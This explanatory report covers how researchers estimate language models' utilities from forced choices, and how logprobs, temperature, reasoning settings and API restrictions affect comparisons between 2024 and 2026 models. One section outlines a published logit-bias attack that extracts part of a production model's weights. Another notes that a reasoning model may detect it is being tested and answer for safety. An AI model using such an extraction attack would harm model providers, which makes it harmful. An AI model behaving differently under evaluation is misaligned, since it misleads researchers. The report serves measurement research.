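# Comparing the Values of Older and Newer Language Models When Reasoning and Sampling Settings Differ

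## How researchers estimate a language model's utilities

Researchers have begun to measure a language model's preferences by describing two outcomes, asking the model which one it prefers, and repeating this for thousands of pairs. They then fit a number to each outcome so that the numbers predict the model's choices. These numbers are the model's *utilities*. The technique comes from psychology and economics, where it has long been used to study human preferences. For a language model, "prefers" means only that it picks one description more often than the other under a stated procedure. The method does not require the model to feel anything about the outcome or to act on it.

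Researchers can ask a model released in 2024 and a model released in 2026 the same questions and compare their utilities. A difference could reflect a change in values or a change in settings. Many newer models generate a long stretch of reasoning before answering, whereas the older ones answered at once, and the settings that researchers can control have also changed. To distinguish these explanations, one needs to know how a model arrives at an answer and how researchers turn answers into utilities.

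### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

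*Temperature* is a setting that divides the logits before the conversion. It is a number that someone chooses when running the model, and it leaves the trained model itself untouched. If only the tokens "A" and "B" matter, with logits zA and zB, then at temperature T:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zA − zB)/T))

If the logit of "A" is 2 and the logit of "B" is 1, the model picks "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking "A" approaches 100%. For a choice between two tokens, the gap between the logits equals the log-odds of the choice at temperature 1, or ln(P(A)/P(B)).

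A researcher can learn the 73% from a single query if the API (the interface through which outside programs query a model) returns *logprobs*, the logarithms of the token probabilities, along with the answer. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

So far the model has answered in a single token, and this kind of choice is called a *direct answer*. A *reasoning model* first generates a *reasoning trace*, a passage of text, sometimes thousands of tokens long, in which it works through the question. A choice that comes after a trace is a *reasoned answer*. Developers train models to reason this way largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems. The model computes its next logits from text that includes the trace, so the scores for "A" and "B" depend on what the trace contains. Because the model samples the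 trace token by token, two runs on the same question can reason differently and end with different letters. *Hybrid models* let the user switch reasoning on or off, and some APIs have a *reasoning effort* setting that influences how much the model reasons.

### Forced choices and choice probabilities

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied the method on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*, using 500 outcomes written as short sentences. Some outcomes are personal and trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some concern public affairs (a 10% fall in global poverty, a federal government shutdown in the United States), and a few concern AI systems (a grant of citizenship to a selection of AIs in Japan). They report testing 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, but the appendix lists 33 models used in most of the experiments, from the GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and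 OLMo families. All 33 are ordinary chat models, not reasoning models.

Each question shows a pair of outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B", asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and instructs the model to respond with only "A" or "B". This format, called *forced-choice elicitation*, does not allow the model to answer "neither" or "equally good" or to explain its choice.

Researchers ask the same question repeatedly because one answer is little evidence of how strongly a model prefers an outcome. A revised version of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025, gives the full sampling details. Each model answered ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with the order reversed, at a temperature of 1.0. The share of the 20 answers that favour outcome x is the estimated *choice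 probability* of x over y. Mazeika and colleagues used these counts even for open-weight models, whose logits anyone running the model can inspect directly.

Twenty answers give a coarse estimate, which can only change in steps of five percentage points. If the true probability is 73%, the count will commonly fall anywhere between 12 and 17. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the resolution is not fine, but they found it sufficient in preliminary experiments, where the utilities changed little when they took more samples. Their sensitivity check is slightly less reassuring, because the fitted utilities of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024, changed more with the number of samples than with the temperature.

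Neither version of the paper contains a run in which a model reasoned before answering. Since the models were told to answer with only a letter and the list contains only chat models, the published results almost certainly rest on direct answers. Mazeika and colleagues link to their code, but one can't tell from the paper's text whether the code includes an optional reasoning prompt.

Researchers reverse the order of the options to deal with *position bias*, the tendency to pick whichever option comes first or has a particular letter. In the paper's example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both when the sum fell to $1,000. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

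If a model answers "A" in all 20 trials, with each order used ten times, each outcome is chosen ten times and the pair is recorded as a 50–50 choice. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as a way of expressing indifference. A person with no opinion might also tick the first box every time. To support this interpretation, they show that across a wide range of models, the utilities predict new choices much better when the data average over both orders.

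That evidence supports averaging more strongly than it supports reading a 50–50 result as indifference. Suppose a model has a fixed bias towards "A", added to whatever preference it has. The bias would decide close comparisons but be outweighed by large differences in value, which is the pattern with the car. Averaging would still improve the fit, but the recorded 50–50 would hide a small real preference that the bias had outweighed in both orders. This hardly matters for ranking outcomes, but it matters more for measuring how far apart two neighbouring outcomes are.

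### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, so collecting 20 answers for each pair would take about 2.5 million queries per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, which required about 179,000 answers from each model.

The algorithm uses the model's earlier answers to choose which pairs of outcomes to compare next. It starts with a random set of comparisons in which every outcome appears twice, and the researchers fit provisional utilities to the answers. In each later round, the algorithm looks for untested pairs whose provisional utilities are close together (in the lowest tenth of differences among untested pairs) and whose outcomes have both had few comparisons so far (in the lowest fifth of pairs by total number of comparisons). It draws up to 500 of these pairs at random, relaxing the thresholds if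 too few qualify and filling any remaining places with random pairs. The model answers the new comparisons, and the researchers refit the utilities. The default settings give 17 such rounds for 500 outcomes.

Favoring close calls is a sensible use of a limited budget, because researchers learn almost nothing from a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact. But random variation and position bias influence the count most in close calls, which make up an unusually large share of the data used to estimate the utilities. For testing, Mazeika and colleagues set aside pairs drawn at random, many of which will be easy.

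### The Thurstonian fit

The last step converts choice probabilities into utilities. If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, a simple ranking would do. Real choices contain noise and the occasional contradiction, so Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity. Every outcome has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². When the model compares x with y, it is as though it drew one value from each distribution, independently, and picked the outcome with the higher value. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Therefore:

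P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

For example, suppose x has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the means is 0.6. The variances add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, whose square root is also 1. The probability that the model picks x is therefore Φ(0.6), or about 73%, so we would expect it to pick x in 14 or 15 of 20 trials.

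In practice, the researcher knows the counts and works backward to estimate the utilities. If x wins 15 of 20 trials, the observed probability is 0.75, so the fraction inside Φ should be about 0.67. One pair isn't enough to determine all four unknowns, but each outcome appears in many comparisons. A computer adjusts all 1,000 parameters (a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes) until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

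Choice data alone cannot determine the absolute size of a model's utilities or their zero point, which matters when comparing models. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the fraction in the formula unchanged, and so every predicted choice stays the same. In the example, means of 1.8 and 0.6 with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 again give 73%. Adding the same constant to every mean also changes no predicted choice.

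The other feature is that the Thurstonian model gets its distances from the choice probabilities. A consistent ranking alone can't supply them, since 1, 2, 3 preserves the same order as 1, 2, 300. The model treats the probabilities as measures of preference strength, so a 60–40 split places two outcomes close together relative to the noise, and a 95–5 split places them far apart. Anything that changes the probabilities can therefore change the distances, even if the order stays the same. Temperature can do this, as in the formula above, where changing it turned the same two logits into 62%, 73% or 88%.

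*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* instead uses a Bradley–Terry model to rank 3,302 values that might conflict in a user's request. In this model, the difference between two values' utilities equals the log-odds of choosing the first over the second. The paper treats each question as a contest between two values and adds a term for questions whose wording favours one side. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian curves have nearly the same shape over most of their range, and they depend on choice probabilities in the same way.

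### What the 2025 experiments found

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the choices were coherent, because a utility scale would mean little if it fitted any set of answers equally well. They used three measures of coherence and compared each with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects that gives a rough measure of capability.

One measure is average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in a pair. Another is how often preferences form cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The third is how accurately the fitted utilities predict the winner in pairs left out of the fit. More capable models did better on all three. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.87 with confidence, 0.76 with predictive accuracy, and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. According to Mazeika and colleagues, cycles occur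 in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models.

The revised version includes a useful baseline, a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" by tossing a coin.

| Measure | Coin-tossing baseline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Cycles among triples (converted from log10) | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The figure for GPT-4o's cycles is hard to reconcile with the claim of less than 1%, because GPT-4o was among the most capable models in the study. The fall from the baseline is still more than tenfold, and the general finding does not depend on the exact threshold.

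The coin-tosser has no leaning, yet its confidence is 58.7%, because 20 tosses rarely split ten and ten. Probability theory predicts 58.8% for 20 fair tosses. The small number of samples alone can therefore add about nine points of apparent decisiveness, and a researcher who counted answers for one model and read logprobs for another would have to allow for this.

Before calculating the 92% accuracy, the researchers reduced each pair to a winner and a loser. The figure therefore shows that the utilities put outcomes in the right order, but it provides little evidence about whether the distances between them are right. There is a strong case that the larger chat models have coherent *rankings*, while the case for precise distances rests on the probabilities themselves.

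Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear predictors on a model's internal activations as it processed a single outcome. These predictors recovered the fitted utilities well in large models and barely at all in small ones. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the utilities they had fitted to forced choices over the same paintings. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two kinds of answer are therefore connected, but they still differed in a substantial minority of cases.

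Several checks tested whether the wording of the question affected the utilities. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, utilities correlated highly across seven languages, across different phrasings and option labels, with and without typing errors, and with and without long passages of unrelated code before the question. The method can also produce low correlations. When a model answered as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. All of these checks required the model to reply with only its choice, so they don't show whether utilities would stay similar if the model reasoned before answering.

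### The problem of comparing generations

The 2025 study reports that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more closely, and it uses the same scale to derive exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues caution that models may assume different backgrounds when compared this way, because the prompt describes an outcome but not the world in which it occurs. For example, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to news of the cure. They found little distortion in practice, but their models came from a fairly narrow period, and the concern grows when one model's training data end years after another's.

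That problem would exist even if both models answered under identical conditions, but conditions often differ between generations. A researcher might have utilities for a chat model from 2024 and want to add a reasoning model from 2026. The researcher may have taken the older model's choice probabilities from logprobs but have to estimate the newer model's from a limited number of answers. The researcher chose the older model's temperature, while the provider may fix the newer model's. The older model gave its letter immediately, while the newer one may write several paragraphs about the two outcomes before it picks.

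The way researchers read the probability, the temperature, and whether the model reasons first can all change at once when they switch to a new model. Each change can alter the utilities a researcher fits to a model, even if its weights stay the same. If the 2026 model appears to care more about global poverty than its predecessor did, researchers cannot tell from the two sets of utilities alone how much of the shift comes from the model and how much from the way it had to answer.

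## What current APIs let a researcher set and see

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, shows what researchers could once get from a single query. A user asked two chat models whether a cashew apple is a berry, insisted on yes or no, and used logprobs to print the probability of each answer. Both models answered "no", but GPT-4o gave "no" a probability of 67.9% and "yes" 32.1%, while GPT-4.1 gave "no" 90.5% and "yes" 9.5%. The log-odds of "no" were therefore 0.75 for GPT-4o and 2.25 for GPT-4.1. Without logprobs, one reply from each model would have shown no difference between them, and 20 sampled replies would have shown it only roughly.

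These chat models also let the researcher set the temperature and *top_p*, a second sampling setting. With top_p at 0.9, the software selects tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, then samples only from those. At the default of 1, it samples from all tokens.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since withdrawn most of these controls from their strongest models, at different times and in a different order.

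### OpenAI's models

The restrictions started with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and its successors. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists temperature, top_p and logprobs among the settings that reasoning models don't support. Users of o3 (April 2025) could choose low, medium or high reasoning effort but couldn't turn reasoning off.

GPT-5 added a "minimal" effort level in August 2025 and kept the restrictions. In a forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, several developers who had been setting a temperature reported that the API now returned an error for any value except 1, the default.

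OpenAI gave some control back in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which has an effort level called "none". OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2* says that for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the API accepts temperature, top_p and logprobs at effort "none" and returns an error at any other level. The original GPT-5 models return an error for these parameters at every effort level. OpenAI applied the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 rule to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

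This rule makes it harder to compare direct and reasoned answers from one model. A researcher can read the probability of a direct answer from the logprobs, but has to estimate the probability of a reasoned answer by sampling repeatedly and counting. The estimation method therefore changes along with the reasoning, unless the researcher ignores the logprobs and counts samples for both.

A researcher can partly get around this by asking the model in the prompt to think and outline its steps, as OpenAI suggests for developers who use effort "none". The model then reasons in visible text, and the API can return the probability of the answer letter that follows. But OpenAI trained the model to reason in a hidden trace, and an outline written at the user's request may not lead to the same choices.

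The rule has also worked less reliably than the guide suggests. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the token they had drawn but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 could return five. A later reply reported that GPT-5.4 now worked but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did not. One logprob is nearly enough for a forced choice between "A" and "B". If the model drew "A" with a probability of 73%, "B" should have most of the remaining 27%, though the researcher can't check whether some of it belonged to a refusal.

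With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI removed reasoning and sampling controls from its most capable models. According to the 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Astra does not support effort "none", custom temperature or top_p values, or logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra still support "none", and developers need to remove the sampling settings and logprobs only at higher effort levels, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Sol does not support "none", so a researcher who upgrades to it from GPT-6 Sol can no longer collect answers given without reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

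GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November in two versions, Astra and Sol. For both, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and logprobs, and to replace "none" or "minimal" with "low".

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic has never offered logprobs for its chat models, so researchers have always had to sample Claude's answers repeatedly and count them. The main changes to its API have been to the sampling and reasoning settings.

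According to Anthropic, the API for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens) to anything but the default. Opus 4.7 also removed the option to set a reasoning budget in tokens, such as 10,000, which Opus 4.6 accepted. Opus 4.7 and later models accept only *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how much to reason, and the developer can influence that amount through the effort setting and the prompt.

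Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reasons unless the developer switches reasoning off. The API allows this only at effort "high" or below, not at the top two levels, "xhigh" and "max". Unlike GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 can therefore still give direct answers, but only at the default temperature and without logprobs. Anthropic recommends low effort over no reasoning where possible, partly because the model sometimes puts internal markup in its visible reply when reasoning is off. A program that expects one letter may fail to read such a reply. Researchers should report how often that happens rather than silently dropping those trials.

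| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? | Custom temperature and top_p | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | It has none | Yes | Yes |
| o3 (April 2025) | No | No | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (November and December 2025) | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
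| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes, and it is off by default | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Yes, at effort "high" or below | No | No |
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own hardware | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes, for every token |

### Probabilities from the Decisions API

OpenAI sells probabilities in one other form, through its Decisions API, which answers questions from a fixed list of options. OpenAI opened the API as a beta on 6 October 2026 and to everyone on 22 October. It runs only on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family.

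The Italian article *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) describes three types of question: whether a statement is true, which the model answers with a probability; which of several options to choose; and where something falls on a scale. In the article's example, a customer complains of being charged twice for an order. The model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the billing department and gives a separate confidence index of 0.93.

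A forced choice between two outcomes fits this format well. The 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues covered about 8,965 pairs, each in two orders, for a total of about 17,930 questions. If each question takes 100 tokens, the full set would use about 1.8 million tokens and cost about 18 cents at the listed price of $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

The meaning of the probabilities is less clear. They could be ordinary token probabilities at a temperature of 1. OpenAI could also have adjusted them so that answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, which would be useful for sorting customer complaints. A question about preferences has no correct answer, so this adjustment would distort the choice probabilities in a way researchers could not interpret. Researchers can test for this because GPT-6 Luna also accepts requests for logprobs at effort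 "none" through the ordinary API. If the two sets of numbers differ on the same pairs, the Decisions API is returning something other than ordinary token probabilities.

### Reading the trace and starting the answer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shows the full reasoning trace of its closed models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field by default, and developers who ask for the text get a summary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* explains that OpenAI either keeps the reasoning on its own servers or returns it in encrypted form, which developers can send back with the next request but cannot read. GPT-5.2 added concise summaries.

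A researcher therefore can't see the reasoning that the final "A" or "B" depended on. The model may have weighed the two outcomes, or it may have concluded that someone was testing it and looked for the safest reply. A summary may not mention this. The researcher can more easily estimate the length of the reasoning, because Anthropic charges for hidden reasoning as output. When the visible reply is one letter, nearly all the billed output tokens are reasoning.

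A researcher can also control an answer by *prefilling* it, which means writing its first words, such as "I prefer option", and having the model continue from there. The next token is then very likely to be a letter. Anthropic's API offered prefilling for earlier Claude models.

With open-weight models, researchers can set any temperature, read the logit of every token, prefill the answer and read the whole reasoning trace. They can also stop the trace halfway and read the logits for "A" and "B" at that point. This makes open-weight models best suited to studying how reasoning changes a choice. The results may not carry over to closed models, because developers train their models differently.

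### Requests that succeed with the wrong settings

An error message at least tells the researcher that a setting had no effect. The more dangerous cases are requests that succeed.

Many researchers reach models through a router or a software library that converts one request format into the formats of many providers. If a provider rejects a custom temperature, the intermediary can pass on the error, or it can delete the setting and send the rest of the request. Some open-source tools delete temperature, top_p and logprobs from every request in which reasoning is active. If a researcher requested a temperature of 0, their records will still list 0 even though the model ran at its default, and nobody can detect the error from the answers alone. This matters because temperature affects how far apart the fitted utilities are.

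Providers can do the same thing themselves. DeepSeek documented this for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. The API accepted a temperature but ignored it, to avoid breaking existing software. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI had started doing this with GPT-5.1 and later models, and that the real top_p was 0.98. This is a guess, and it conflicts with OpenAI's guide. If it is right, a model that gives "A" a probability of 98.5% and "B" 1.5% would never answer "B", however many times the researcher asked, because "A" alone passes the top_p threshold. A researcher can roughly check whether the temperature setting works by sending the same question many times at two very different temperatures. Equally varied answers suggest that the setting did nothing.

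Default settings can also change between models, even if the researcher's script doesn't. Reasoning effort defaulted to medium on GPT-5, to none on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and to medium again on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A researcher who changed only the model name would have collected answers with reasoning, then without it, then with it again. If the fitted utilities shifted and then returned over those releases, the defaults alone could explain it. Anthropic similarly turned reasoning on by default in Opus 5, after leaving it off by default in Opus 4.8.

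The switch can also cause missing answers. On Opus 5, the limit on output tokens covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a script that allows ten tokens for one letter will cut the model off before it answers. A researcher who raises the limit to, say, 2,000 tokens may still lose the trials with the longest reasoning traces. If the model reasons longest about close calls, most of the missing answers will come from those pairs, which supply much of the information about distances between utilities.

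Some changes are smaller and easier to miss. The model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI, that model was replaced four times between June and November 2026, so two datasets labeled "chat-latest" may come from different models. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also places the text of a request's instructions field after the main input. If a researcher puts "answer only A or B" in that field, the instruction comes after the two outcomes in GPT-6.2's prompt but before them in the prompts of earlier models.

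Effort levels can also mislead researchers, because the same label does not mean the same thing on every model. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it tells developers to retest the levels instead of keeping an old setting. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, advises users who move to GPT-5.6 to try both their current level and the one below it, because the model needs fewer tokens than earlier generations did. OpenAI has also added levels above "high", which was the top level on o3. GPT-5.6 offers none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

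Versions of one model can also accept different reasoning effort levels. A user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that the standard GPT-5.2 accepted every level from none to xhigh except minimal, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted nothing below medium, and the ChatGPT version accepted only medium.

Researchers who compare an older and a newer model "at high effort" have therefore matched only the name of the setting. The number of reasoning tokens per answer is a better measure of how much each model reasoned, but it is imperfect because a newer model may get further in 500 tokens than its predecessor did in 2,000.

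### Why providers restrict access

OpenAI publicly explained one of these restrictions when it introduced o1 in September 2024. It said it had decided to hide the raw trace after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning. Its changelog and developer guides list the limits on temperature and logprobs without giving reasons, and Anthropic likewise states its sampling rule without explanation. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users speculated that OpenAI wanted to keep the reasoning stable or that the model now adjusts its own sampling, but nobody from the company confirmed either idea.

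Stability is a plausible reason for fixing the temperature. In a one-letter reply, the temperature affects the sampling of one token, but in a reasoned answer it affects every token of the trace. If raising the temperature increased the chance of a seriously wrong token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such token in a 3,000-token trace would rise from 26% to 95%. A concern for stability would also explain why OpenAI allowed custom temperatures on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when reasoning was off.

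Companies have had a specific reason to be careful with logprobs since March 2024, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The attack relies on the last step of the model's computation. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W h

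The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d is typically a few thousand. Every list of 100,000 logits is a combination of the same d columns of W. If an attacker collects complete lists of logits for many prompts, each list after the first d will be a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can count the independent lists to find d, which companies often keep secret, and then use further algebra to recover W up to an unknown linear transformation.

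APIs returned logprobs for only a few top tokens, so Carlini and colleagues used *logit bias*, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit, to raise one token after another into the top few and reconstruct the full list. They recovered the whole matrix for two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same property to estimate the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published the same month. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack.

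The attack is a good explanation for limits on combining logprobs with logit bias, but a weaker one for removing logprobs altogether. A company can block the reconstruction and still return the probabilities of a few top tokens, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Luna.

Concern about imitation probably accounts for more of it. A competitor can train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. A token's probabilities carry more information than the token alone, and a full reasoning trace carries even more. This would explain why OpenAI hides the trace on the closed reasoning models it sells through its API, and why it has removed logprobs from the most capable of those models but not from cheaper ones. The explanation fits OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage in 2024, but for logprobs it remains an inference. Few customers use logprobs, so a simpler possibility is that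 a company redesigning its API around long reasoning doesn't think them worth maintaining.

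## What the probability of a direct answer measures

A comparison between generations may use logprobs for the older model and counts of answers for the newer one, so we need to know whether both procedures estimate the same number. For one-token answers, we can work this out from the logits.

The formula in the first section assumed that only "A" and "B" matter, but a model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token i at temperature T as:

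P(i) = e^(zi/T) / Σj e^(zj/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for "A" as for "B". If a researcher discards all other tokens and rescales the two letters so that they add up to 1, the sum cancels:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zA − zB)/T))

p is the probability that the model answers "A", given that it answers with one of the two letters. Logprobs describe the model at a temperature of 1, so the difference between two of them equals the difference between the logits. If an API returns −0.51 for "A" and −1.61 for "B", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, the difference between the logprobs is 1.10, and p is 0.75.

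### The probability that the formula discards

In that example, a fifth of the probability lies on other tokens. The formula would also give 0.75 if the letters had probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, although the model would then almost never reply with a letter. It might refuse, or start with "Sure" or "I". Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens the *option mass*. It is 0.80 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, but p is 0.75 in both.

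Refusals can change the result because methods count them differently. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reads values from logits by rescaling over the option letters, as above. When it samples text instead, it splits each reply without a valid option equally among all the options. Suppose a model choosing between two options refuses 40% of the time and picks "A" in 90% of its other replies. Rescaling gives "A" a probability of 0.90, but splitting the refusals gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, a difference due entirely to how refusals are counted.

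A less obvious problem is that most models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, and some put most of the probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two sets of tokens could change the top answer on more than half of the questions. According to Guo and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that changing only how this space was handled could change accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 11% and change how the models ranked.

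The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same option, as *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) does. But a researcher has to apply the temperature before adding. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.3 without a space and 0.3 with one, and "B" has a single token with a probability of 0.4. The model answers "A" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but it always answers "B" at a temperature of 0 because "B" is the most likely single token.

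Researchers who have logprobs can set a minimum for the option mass. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the five tokens that the API returns, and excludes conditions with a total below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. Researchers who count answers can estimate the option mass from the share of replies that are valid letters, if they also record the invalid ones.

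### Why counts estimate the same number

At a temperature of 1, the software draws its answer from the same distribution that the logprobs describe. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.20, 1,000 calls should return about 600 replies of "A", 200 of "B" and 200 of something else. Without the last group, "A" makes up 600 of the remaining 800 replies, or 0.75. The number of "A"s among n valid answers follows a binomial distribution with probability p, so the share of "A"s is an unbiased estimate of p.

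This requires the researcher to treat replies the same way under both procedures. Top_p has to stay at 1, and the counts have to come from the first token. If the fall in poverty is option B and the model writes "A fall in poverty would be better", the reply counts as an "A" in the logprobs because its first token is "A", but someone reading it would record a "B".

The API must also return logprobs for both answer letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, compares sampled first tokens with logprobs at a temperature of 1. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's API returned the 20 most likely tokens, and the answer labels were consistently among them.

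A single sampled answer often differs from the most likely one. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) derives the minimum rate at which generated answers must disagree with probability-based ones, which depends on how dominant the most likely token is. If the most likely answer letter has a probability of 0.7, a single sampled answer differs from it 30% of the time, even though both come from the same distribution.

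Switching from logprobs to counts therefore changes how precisely a researcher knows p without changing what p means, but only if the model does not reason first.

### What 20 answers can distinguish

The standard error of a share based on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 answers and p = 0.7, it is about 0.10. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,100 answers for a single pair.

The error in p shrinks as p approaches 1, but equal steps in p correspond to larger and larger steps in utility, so a small error in p can still be a large error in utility. The last column below gives the gap between two utilities relative to their noise, which is the number inside Φ in the Thurstonian formula.

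| True p | Standard error with 20 answers | Chance that all 20 agree | Log-odds | Utility gap relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.067 | 12% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.049 | 36% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.022 | 82% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 98% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

When all 20 answers agree, the estimate is 0 or 1 and the count has *saturated*. Pairs with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 can both easily produce a unanimous count, although the utility gap is nearly twice as large for the second pair. A true probability as low as 0.86 would produce 20 identical answers about 5% of the time. When p is 0.999, a researcher would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "B". With logprobs, a researcher can distinguish 0.95 from 0.999 in one query.

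Lower temperatures make counts saturate sooner. Shen and colleagues note that five samples at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, have an 81% chance of missing an option with a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59%.

Saturation is probably common in chat models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Google's open-weight model Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the probability was spread much more widely across tokens. At 0.995, all 20 answers would agree about 90% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because the first word of a maths solution isn't a choice between outcomes. However, GPT-4o's high average confidence in the study by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that its answers were also unanimous for many pairs.

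In an extreme case from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B had to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, and it named only two airports across 300 separate calls. When it instead wrote a probability for each destination in a single reply, it listed 35. The paper treats the longer list as the richer measurement, which may be right for simulating travelers. But the model's sampled choices really are concentrated on two airports, and the probabilities it states are a different quantity from its probability of choosing each destination.

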